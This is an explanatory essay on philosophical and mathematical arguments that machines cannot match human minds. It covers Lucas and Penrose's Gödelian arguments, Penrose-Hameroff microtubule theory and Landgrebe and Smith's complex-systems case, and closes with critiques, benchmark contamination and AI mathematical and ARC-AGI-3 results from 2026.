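Feferman points out in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that even Peano arithmetic can prove that G(F) is equivalent to the consistency of F. So F can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. But F can prove the conditional "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true". G(F) amounts to the claim that a computer searching F for a contradiction would never stop.

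### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows:

1. A machine that does arithmetic is a physical version of a formal system, because it has a definite number of parts and types of operation.
2. If the system is consistent, the machine can't produce its Gödel sentence as true.
3. A human mind can see that this sentence is true.
4. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

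Lucas compared the dispute to a game. His opponent, who believes a machine can match the human mind, first specifies a machine, and Lucas points to its Gödel sentence. The opponent may then improve the machine, but Lucas can find the new machine's Gödel sentence too.

Turing had already answered an argument of this kind in 1950. He pointed out that people often give wrong answers too, and that beating one machine is a "petty triumph", since another machine might get that question right. Lucas replied that he doesn't have to beat every machine at once, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must think it is some particular machine, and he can beat whichever one they choose. This is a fair reply to Turing, but it requires Lucas to be able to see that the Gödel sentence of any machine is true, including one as complicated as a brain.

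Lucas expected machines to outdo people in many ways, and he admitted that the question they cannot answer is niggling and even trivial. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, his argument, if correct, would show that nobody could build a machine with human cognitive abilities even in principle. But Lucas himself allowed that a very complicated artefact might one day answer its own Gödel question. He would then say that its builders had created a mind out of valves and relays, and that it was no longer a machine "within the meaning of the act". So even if Lucas is right about everything, his argument restricts what we may call a machine but does not rule out artificial intelligence in principle.

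### Adding the missing sentence

A machine can be given the Gödel sentence it cannot prove as a new axiom. It can even add the axiom itself, because Gödel sentences can be written by a mechanical procedure. Let M0 be Peano arithmetic, let M1 be M0 with its Gödel sentence G(M0) as an extra axiom, let M2 be M1 with G(M1), and so on. A short program can generate these systems forever, and another can combine them all into one system that proves every G(Mn).

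The gathered system has its own Gödel sentence, and Lucas says that a mind will recognize it and so outdo the system. But a program can add that sentence too and begin another series of additions. Logicians number these stages with ordinals, which continue past all the whole numbers. Feferman recounts Turing's 1939 discovery that, by adding statements of consistency along the ordinals, one can eventually prove every true sentence that, like G(F), states that a particular program never stops. However, no algorithm fixed in advance can handle all the stages.

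Lucas's argument requires that people can continue past the point where any given algorithm fails, and he has not shown that they can. Human mathematicians also find it harder and harder to tell whether a new stage is legitimate, and perhaps they too eventually reach one that is too complex for them.

### Who knows that the machine is consistent?

The weak point in Lucas's argument is the claim that a mind can see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true. As Putnam pointed out in 1960, Gödel's theorem shows only that the sentence is true if the machine is consistent. Both the human and the machine can prove this conditional, so to get any further, the human has to know that the machine is consistent.

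Most mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and both they and a computer can prove it in a stronger system such as set theory. But for an unfamiliar system, it may be extremely hard to tell whether it is consistent, even if the system takes only a few lines to describe. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of Peano arithmetic with an extra axiom, the Riemann hypothesis, which is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. Because the hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that a certain program never stops, the enlarged system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true.

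In 2018 nobody knew whether it was true, so anyone who claimed to see that this system was consistent would have been claiming to know the answer to the most famous open problem in mathematics. A mathematician and an AI model together found a proof in November 2026.

Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people are inconsistent machines. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that people won't say just anything, and that they drop a principle when they find that it leads to a contradiction, so their inconsistencies are mistakes rather than a policy. This is a good reason to think that we aren't hopelessly inconsistent, but it doesn't show that our principles are free of contradiction. Lucas himself mentions that the common-sense theory of sets seemed obvious until logicians found a contradiction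 in it.

In the end he argued that we must assume our own consistency if thought is to be possible at all. But assuming something isn't the same as knowing it, and a machine could also assume its own consistency without treating this as proved.

### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more careful than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve, or both. He meant problems about whether certain equations have whole-number solutions.

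He supposes that a machine proves exactly what people can prove, and that all of it is true. By the incompleteness theorem, there is some truth the machine cannot prove, so people cannot prove it either. He concludes that if people can prove every truth, no such machine exists.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he didn't think he had proved it. He accepted that a machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that we might come across it. If we did, we could never be mathematically certain that everything it proved was correct.

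Koellner makes this exact. He considers everything that an idealised human mind could prove, and adopts assumptions that are generous to Lucas and Penrose. This mind knows every truth of elementary logic, draws every conclusion that follows from what it knows, is never wrong, and knows what it knows. Gödel's either-or is a theorem in this framework. The logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson worked out which claims about machines the same assumptions allow:

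| Claim | Is it consistent with the assumptions? |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what the idealised mind can prove | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The idealised mind knows that some machine does so | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the idealised mind knows to be the one | No (Reinhardt) |

The idealised mind could know that it is a machine without knowing which one, just as a caretaker may know that one of the keys on a ring opens the cellar without knowing which. Koellner suspects that people thought they had refuted the general claim that the mind is a machine because they had correctly seen that the last claim in the table is false.

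These results prove that nobody can show that the mind isn't a machine from these assumptions alone, which seem to include everything that Lucas and the early Penrose relied on. The results don't prove that the mind is a machine.

The idealised mind is also very unlike a human one. Most of the logical truths it knows contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Real mathematicians prove only a finite number of theorems, so a computer could print all of them. Maudlin made this point about Penrose's own lifetime output. Penrose (1996) answered that by this reasoning no observation could support a physical theory, since some program could always reproduce the data. He added that whoever stored the right answers in the computer would first need to understand mathematics. This second point is a good reply to a machine like Block's look-up table, but not to one that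 works out its own answers.

### Penrose's arguments

Penrose revived the subject in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His original argument runs like this:

1. Suppose that mathematicians find truths by following an algorithm F, and that they could know F to be sound.
2. Then they could know that G(F) is true.
3. F can't establish G(F).
4. So mathematicians are not following an algorithm that they could know to be sound.

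This conclusion is correct, and Koellner proves a version of it. But mathematicians might be following a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound. Penrose tried to rule this out by arguing that F would consist of axioms and rules, that mathematicians would find each axiom obviously true, and that they would hardly rely on rules they found dubious.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, objected that F might be a simulation of an entire brain, or a neural network, with no list of axioms to inspect. Logicians can translate any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program.

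Penrose accepted that an unknowable algorithm is logically possible but doubted that it was plausible. He found it hard to believe that natural selection had given our ancestors an algorithm that could handle the subtlest parts of set theory, since they had no use for it. He thought selection had favoured a general ability to understand instead. That seems right, but he also says that this ability is not computational, which is what he needed to show.

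*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which most reviewers missed. In simplified form, it goes:

1. Suppose that F captures all my methods of mathematical proof.
2. I know that my methods are sound. So if the supposition is true, F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the supposition added as an axiom.
3. So if the supposition is true, G(F′) is true.
4. F′ can't prove G(F′).
5. But I have just derived G(F′) from the supposition by my own methods, and F′ contains both.
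6. This is a contradiction, so F doesn't capture my methods. The same goes for any other formal system.

This is cleverer than anything in Lucas, because nobody has to inspect F and see that it is sound. Chalmers found no quick refutation, and decided that the trouble lies in the claim "I know that my methods are sound". He showed that this claim leads to a contradiction by itself. Take the sentence "I do not believe this sentence", and imagine a reasoner who is certain of being consistent:

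1. If I believed the sentence, I would believe that I believe it. I would also believe what it states, which is that I don't. So I would be inconsistent.
2. I am consistent, so I don't believe it.
3. But that is what the sentence states, so it is true, and now I believe it.

These steps lead the reasoner to a contradiction without assuming that the reasoner is a computer. Chalmers concluded that we should give up certainty about our own soundness. We may well be sound, but we can't know it beyond all doubt.

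Penrose replied that his reasoner needs to be certain only about sentences stating that some program never stops. "I do not believe this sentence" isn't such a sentence if the reasoner isn't a computer. He saw no contradiction in an imaginary oracle that judges all such sentences correctly and trusts its own judgements.

This is a reasonable defence, but logicians who tried to state the whole argument precisely ran into other problems. The argument needs a notion of truth that applies to sentences about truth, and such notions easily produce paradoxes. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, built DTK, a natural system with such a notion. He proved that Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK, and that neither half of Gödel's either-or can be proved or refuted there. Stern, in *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, found that no consistent theory allows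 a straightforward version of the argument. He also found a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but considered the resulting argument implausible. *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends the two steps that Koellner rejected, but still finds the argument partly inconclusive.

Like Penrose, Feferman found it extremely implausible that the mind works like a computer, but he said that the argument from Gödel did nothing to strengthen this view. His own reason was that mathematicians rely on insight, inspiration and rules of thumb rather than searching through all possible proofs until one ends with the right statement. That is true, but the AI systems that now prove theorems don't search through all possible proofs either.

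### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, reach a limit that resembles Penrose's by adding a condition. They define three properties of an AI system:

- It is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- It is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

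They prove that no system can have all three. In the simplest version of their proof, a system A takes a program as input and outputs whether it always stops. Someone writes a program that runs A on the program's own code. This program runs for ever if A outputs "it stops", and stops at once if A outputs anything else.

An accurate A can't answer "it stops", because giving that answer would make it false. So the program does stop, and anyone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines, which solves a problem that A can't. The result also covers problems with a time limit. For any number of steps T, there is a program that people who trust A can easily show will not finish within T steps, but A has to run for nearly T steps before it can give that answer.

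The proof is correct, but it doesn't separate people from machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that it separates people from every AI. A second AI that trusted A could give the right answer as easily as a person. The same problem also arises for people. Suppose someone asks Alice, "Is it true that you won't answer yes to this question?" If she says yes, she is wrong, so an accurate Alice must stay silent. Everyone who trusts her then knows that the correct answer is yes, so by this standard neither Alice nor any other accurate and trusted person reasons at human level.

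An AI can also escape the limit by making mistakes, as people do and as all of today's language models do.

### Quantum events in microtubules

Gödel thought that if the mind surpasses every machine, it can't be reduced to the brain, because the brain appears to be a finite machine. Penrose instead treats the mind as physical and proposes changing our physics. He reasons that if people can do something no computer can, and people are made of matter, then some physical process must be impossible for any computer to simulate.

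Ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't provide a non-computable process, since a Turing machine can calculate its predictions, if often very slowly. Penrose therefore relies on a future theory that would explain how the quantum world gives rise to the everyday one. He expects this theory to be non-computable and acknowledges that nobody has discovered it yet.

The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that such physics might operate in the brain's microtubules, tiny protein tubes that give cells their shape and carry material around inside them. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, proteins in the microtubules enter superpositions, quantum states that combine two arrangements at once. Gravity makes each superposition collapse after roughly ħ/E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E measures the difference in gravity between the two arrangements. They propose that the collapses are moments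 of experience and that their outcomes are not computable.

As with Pearce's conjecture, the usual objection is that the brain's warmth would destroy these superpositions much too soon. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that they would last about 10^-13 seconds in a microtubule, and about 10^-20 seconds if they involved a neuron both firing and not firing. The brain processes that matter for thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times as long as his figure for microtubules.

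Hameroff and two physicists, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszynski, replied in 2002 that Tegmark had based his calculation on superpositions whose two arrangements were much further apart than the theory requires. They estimated that the superpositions would last 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. That is still too short, but they suggested that ordered water and gel around the microtubules might protect the superpositions for longer. Nobody has measured such protection in a living neuron.

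Experiments with anaesthetics have given the theory some indirect support. Hameroff thinks anaesthetics remove consciousness by acting on microtubules. In 2024 Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, then had them breathe 4 percent isoflurane. On average the treated rats took 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex that turns them upright, a large effect of about 1.9 standard deviations. In 2025 Wiest argued that a quantum account of consciousness best explains findings like this.

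The experiment is evidence that microtubules are involved in how isoflurane works. But stabilising them could affect neurons in many ordinary ways, for example by changing how material moves along the microtubules. The delay doesn't show that superposition was involved, and it has no bearing on whether the brain does anything non-computable. Yeast and oak trees also have microtubules, so the theory still has to explain why only some organisms with microtubules can do mathematics. As Chalmers noted, a reader who rejects the argument from Gödel has little reason left to believe that physics is non-computable.

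Even if Penrose and Hameroff are right, engineers could build a device that uses the same physics, as Chalmers argues in *The Singularity*. Biochemists already assemble microtubules in test tubes.

### Mathematics by machines in 2026

Penrose also predicted in 1996 that a computer without genuine understanding would usually be "found out, when subjected to sensitive enough questioning". *Shadows of the Mind* includes a dialogue with a robot mathematician that talks fluently about logic. Penrose said he certainly didn't believe a computer-controlled robot could talk like that, but language models now do.

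AI models have also done mathematics that people had tried and failed to do. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a member of staff told the company's AI model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the zeros of a certain function. Claude failed to prove it, but raised the share of zeros known to obey it from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. By October an AI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, and human experts had worked through the proof. One mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

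On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

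People still directed some of the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result also does not show that unaided humans could not have solved the problem. Understanding AI notes that mathematicians are still studying a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

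The amount of human direction varied in other results from the same autumn:

- **Fermat's Last Theorem.** Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, so the idea of the proof was human. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked version in 11 days.
- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** This was the conjecture that any method of solving a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, takes exponentially longer as the puzzle grows. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model found the central algorithm with no human input.
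- **VP ≠ VNP.** This conjecture from the 1970s implies that no short series of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent of a large table of numbers. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof written by AI, with a version that a computer can check, as Aaronson reported on his blog.

If Penrose's argument implied that computers would fall behind people in mathematical research, these results refute it. They also weaken his claim that an unknowable algorithm is implausible. Nobody can tell by inspecting the billions of numbers inside a language model whether its reasoning is sound, and often it isn't. But the model generates proofs, a separate program rejects the invalid ones, and together they produce new mathematics. Human mathematicians may work in a similar way, by having ideas they can't fully explain and then checking them.

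AI's success at proving theorems in Lean does not refute the logical claim, however. Lean is a formal system, so if it is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose were arguing about everything an idealised mind could prove given unlimited time. A finite list of successes can't show that a machine could match such a mind, or that people surpass machines. Nobody has produced a case in which a mathematician proved a Gödel sentence that a computer could not also prove from the same assumptions.

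### Intelligence as understanding

Penrose has another answer to these successes. In *Shadows of the Mind* he holds that intelligence requires understanding and understanding requires awareness. On this view, a computer that proves the Riemann hypothesis without being aware of anything would not be intelligent, and whatever understanding went into the proof came from Alpöge and the people whose mathematics Claude had learned.

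This answer has some force because mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet understand why. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version of the proof that people could read. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives a simple example of the difference. Both 5 and 13 are sums of two squares, and so is their product, since 65 = 8² + 1². The same is true of any two such numbers. Multiplying out the algebra proves this, but the result still looks like a coincidence. Another proof uses numbers that involve the square root of −1. Each sum of two squares measures the size of one of these numbers, and multiplying the numbers multiplies their sizes, so the result is what one would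 expect.

Avigad thinks a theory of mathematical understanding should be a theory of abilities, such as seeing how someone could have discovered a proof. He wants to study these abilities whether they belong to a student, a neural network or a whole community of mathematicians. We can test a machine for this kind of understanding by asking it to shorten its proof, explain why the steps come in that order, or use the same idea on a different problem. The 250,000 pages failed by this standard, but that was only one model in one month, and experts did manage to make sense of the AI's proof of the weaker hypothesis.

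If understanding instead means awareness, Penrose may be right that computers lack it, but he can no longer argue that this lack keeps them from proving theorems.

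## Whether complex systems such as the brain can be modelled at all

Penrose's theory depends on physics that nobody has discovered. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), accept that the brain obeys the laws we already know, but argue that nobody will ever turn those laws into a working model of it. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Slightly simplified, their argument is:

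1. AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to a human's.
2. The only way to build it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, we need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith think that engineers won't even match the general intelligence of a crow, and that AGI is as hopeless as a perpetual motion machine. Dreyfus argued in 1972 that AI based on logic was bound to fail, but he drew on the philosophy of Martin Heidegger, whereas Landgrebe and Smith rely on the mathematics of complex systems.

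### What counts as complex

A mechanical watch is complicated, but it isn't complex in this sense. Landgrebe and Smith would call it a logic system, meaning one whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, lists the seven features by which they identify complex systems:

- The system evolves, gaining and losing parts and sometimes whole kinds of part.
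- Different parts interact in different ways, as proteins do in a cell. For planets, mass and motion are enough.
- Several of the basic physical forces act in it together.
- It is non-ergodic, so averages can mislead about what it will do.
- Energy from outside keeps it from settling down.
- The border between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
- It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can become large ones later.

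Living things generally have all seven of the properties that Landgrebe and Smith attribute to complex systems. They claim that no model of such a system can be both "synoptic" and "adequate". A synoptic model is one that engineers could use to build the system or reproduce its behaviour, and an adequate model is accurate enough for their purpose.

Complex systems can sometimes be predicted. No general formula gives the paths of three bodies that attract one another by gravity, but approximations can be very good. Simon, a philosopher in Montreal, mentions NASA's DART spacecraft, which hit an asteroid 160 metres wide, 7 million miles away, and changed its course. He agrees that asteroids are a fairly easy case and that nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead. For the sake of argument, he grants that systems with all seven features can't be modelled adequately, and asks what would follow.

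### A gamble that pays on average and ruins almost everyone

Non-ergodicity is central to Landgrebe and Smith's argument. A process is ergodic if the average along one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Throwing a die is ergodic, because one person who throws it a million times will get nearly the same average as a million people who throw it once each.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies a player's entire wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5 percent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, a loss of about 5 percent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). Over a long game, almost every player wins about half the rounds and so loses wealth at about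 this rate.

| Rounds played | Average over all players | Player with equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 |

A few very lucky players pull up the average. After 100 rounds, only about one player in seven has more than $100. A financial adviser who looked only at the average would recommend a game that ruins nearly everyone.

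The example shows that an average can mislead. It doesn't show that non-ergodic processes can't be modelled, because a few lines of arithmetic were enough to work out what happens to the typical player. Landgrebe and Smith answer that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. That may be true, but then non-ergodicity alone can't be what makes those systems impossible to model, and their case depends on the other features in the list.

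### The step to machine learning

A program that learns from examples adjusts itself until its average error on them is low:

Average error = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(x_i), y_i), added up over the n examples

Here f is the program, x_i is an input such as a photograph, and y_i is the right answer. The loss measures how far the program's answer is from the right one. A low average loss in training reliably predicts future success only if future cases come from the same distribution, meaning each kind of case turns up as often as it did in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition never holds for human behaviour, because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic. If so, even excellent results in training and testing would not guarantee anything about how the program will perform later.

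The problem is real, since programs that read one hospital's X-rays well often do worse at another. But it differs from non-ergodicity. In the gamble, the odds of multiplying by 1.5 or 0.6 never change, so a program that learned them from past rounds would have the right odds for every later round.

A machine may succeed even if nobody can guarantee that it will. Nobody can guarantee that a nurse who trained in Leeds will do well in Lagos, where the patients and diseases are different, but many nurses manage such moves. Anyone who learns from the past has to act in a future that may not resemble it. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need to explain why brains can cope with this and machines can't.

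### What it means to cope

Simon finds two arguments in the book. He calls one of them the coping argument:

1. No computation can adequately and synoptically model certain complex systems.
2. People cope.
3. If the brain were a computer, people could cope only by adequately and synoptically modelling some of these systems.
4. So the brain is not a computer.

He objects that "cope" has two meanings. It could mean doing as well as someone who had adequate models of the weather, the stock market and other people. Nobody copes in that sense. People pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion because they don't know what the weather will do, and most investors fail to beat the market. "Cope" could also mean getting by with rules of thumb. People do cope in that sense, but a computer can follow rules of thumb too, so it wouldn't need adequate models either.

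In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, Simon (2023) points out that computer models, despite their faults, are arguably the best tools people have for coping with hurricanes. He also doubts that complexity alone explains human success, since a hurricane is also complex and chaotic but doesn't last long.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that muddling through takes more than rules of thumb. To support that answer, they would have to describe something that people can do in an unpredictable world but no computer could. Simon thinks such examples are very hard to find.

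### Copying one brain or building another

Simon calls the other argument the emulation argument, although it opposes Chalmers's argument of the same name:

1. No computation can adequately and synoptically model certain complex systems.
2. The brain is one of these systems.
3. So no computer can emulate a brain closely enough.
4. If no computer can do that, the brain is not a computer.

"Emulate" also has two meanings. It can mean reproducing what a particular system does, or producing something that behaves like systems of that kind. To emulate a particular hurricane in the first sense, a model would have to predict which houses it will hit, which is usually impossible more than a few hours ahead. But a model can easily produce an imaginary hurricane that behaves as hurricanes do. Similarly, it may be impossible to build a copy of Simon that would make every hard choice exactly as he would.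 But AGI only requires human-level intelligence, and a system could have that while making different choices from any particular person.

Simon adds that an artificial neural network runs on a computer, yet we couldn't predict it exactly either unless we knew its precise settings, because one slightly stronger connection might change a decision and everything that followed.

He compares AGI to the music of the 1980s. The SP-1200, a popular drum machine, could not reproduce the subtle timing of a human drummer, but people made real music with it. Anyone who says that machine intelligence isn't real intelligence has to show that its differences from human intelligence make it unintelligent.

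Landgrebe and Smith might instead claim that intelligence requires a system with all seven features, whether or not it copies a human brain. Simon replies that digital systems can have such features too. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules, and often the only way to find out what the cells will do is to run the game. A neural network keeps changing during training and can get stuck in one region of its possible settings, which makes the process non-ergodic. Researchers can also program clusters of living neurons, which are as complex as any tissue.

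### Practical and logical impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith say that by "impossible" they mainly mean mathematically impossible, like solving the halting problem. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they never give a proof of this kind. He separates two claims:

- We know of no mathematical method for modelling complex systems.
- There can be no such method.

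According to Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith assert that no method for modelling complex systems such as the brain can exist, but offer evidence only that we don't have one. They do expect that we never will, because finding one would take discoveries even more far-reaching than calculus, and they say that physicists as great as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought no such advance would ever come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus, but their descendants invented it.

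He also rejects the comparison with perpetual motion, because a perpetual motion machine would violate well-established laws of physics, while AGI violates no known law. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

In their 2026 paper, they come close to conceding Rapaport's point. They write that simulating a brain could be possible in principle and still be compatible with their claim, the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models". This practical limit may well be permanent for the most detailed models, since it is hard to see how anyone could measure the state of every particle in a living brain. But it rules out AGI only if a machine needs a model that detailed.

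### Must a machine model the brain to match it?

Rapaport thinks a partial model may be enough. A balloonist doesn't need to know where each atom of gas is, and most of that information would only be a distraction. He quotes the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that all thinking has to ignore most of the world, because anyone who tried to take in everything couldn't act. When Landgrebe and Barry Smith say that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, Rapaport answers that human drivers don't have that reliability either.

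The weakest premise in the book's argument is that AGI requires an emulation of the human nervous system. People brewed beer for thousands of years without a model of yeast, and evolution produced brains without any model. Landgrebe and Smith are right that computers run algorithms, and every algorithm can be called a mathematical model, but it need not be a model of a brain. A chess program, for example, uses a model of chess to beat human players, though nobody has modelled their brains.

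Landgrebe and Smith discussed a case like this, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. They called it a stunning achievement but said its methods suited only narrow problems with fixed rules. Conversation was their main example of a task without fixed rules. According to Rapaport, they wrote that nobody could "even begin to collect" enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. They expected machines to keep asking routine questions in reply to urgent cries for help.

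OpenAI released ChatGPT in the year the book came out. Language models still make mistakes, but they can talk sensibly about almost anything, and judges in Turing tests have often taken them for people. Their developers trained them on a huge amount of text and did not need to model a human nervous system. Landgrebe and Smith also held that mastering language would be enough for AGI, so they need to explain what today's models still lack.

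### Neural networks and simulated physics

Some defenders of AGI appeal to the universal approximation theorems, which several mathematicians and computer scientists proved in 1989. These theorems concern networks with a single layer of units between input and output. Suppose f is any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and ε is any error above zero, however small. Then there is a network g for which

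|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every input x in that range

If intelligent behaviour is a function from what people perceive to what they do, it seems that some network could reproduce it as closely as we like.

Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorem shows only that such a network exists, not that training would find it. They also object, less convincingly, that the theorem covers fixed functions with a bounded range of inputs, while the real world is open and may contain no stable function to learn. But eyes and cameras both register only a limited range of light, so their inputs are bounded. And if a woman answers the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday, the function can still be fixed, as long as its input includes what happened to her in between. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that networks' ability to represent functions is not the limiting factor.

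Another common reply to them is that a universal computer could simulate any physical system, including a brain. They object that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment, though they don't claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable once its equations were known.

But a real brain isn't a predictive model of an open environment either. Suppose engineers had an exact simulation of a nurse's brain and gave it the same sights and sounds the nurse receives. In an unforeseen emergency, it would do what she would do. If responding as she does isn't enough for intelligence, then the nurse isn't intelligent either.

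### Contaminated tests

Landgrebe and Smith also try to explain away the high scores that AI systems get on standard tests, known as benchmarks. If a test's questions and answers are on the web, a model's training data may include them, a problem researchers call contamination.

Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems. The best models were solving nearly 80 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of these problems. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on this selection. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes code that was never public, leading models scored about 23 percent at first, though Landgrebe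 and Smith note that its tasks are also longer and harder.

Landgrebe and Smith report similar problems elsewhere. When researchers hid a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, some models could fill it in, which suggests that they had seen the question before. On Chatbot Arena, where the public votes for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see these as cases of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

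This is good evidence that some scores are too high. But some of the flawed SWE-bench tests rejected correct solutions, which made models look worse than they were. Contamination also can't explain how AI systems solved open problems in mathematics, since there were no published proofs to memorise.

Landgrebe and Smith admit that models still achieve lower but measurable results on tests designed to resist contamination, and that bad benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible.

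### A test on games nobody has seen

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail a test if researchers keep its material out of training and constantly renew it, because, they say, machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". A token is a word or a fragment of one. Taken literally, the prediction is already false, since almost any long paragraph that somebody types is a new sequence of tokens, and language models routinely respond sensibly to such paragraphs. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean unfamiliar kinds of problem.

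ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of that. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes it as a set of new games without instructions, in which players have to explore, work out the goal, learn how things behave and plan their moves. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize points out that nobody can memorise the games used for the official scores, because the organisers keep them hidden.

Models take the test in two ways. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this setup discards the model's reasoning after each action. The adapted setup uses the model developer's own memory features, which preserve earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

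| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | under 1% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The November scores on the adapted setup come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported the scores on the standard setup that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

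The gap between the setups matters less than it seems. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that GPT-6 Astra owed its record scores to heavily optimised prompts. But ARC Prize says the adapted setup gives the model a better memory and no hints about the games. The people who took the test could remember what they had been thinking a moment before, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison. Even on the standard setup, the best score rose from under 1 percent to 79 percent in eight months.

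The models didn't succeed by trying everything, either. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-6 Astra with about 500 members of the public. On the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 percent of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people. In the standard setup, the model invented a compact notation for its notes, recording a plan in one game as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

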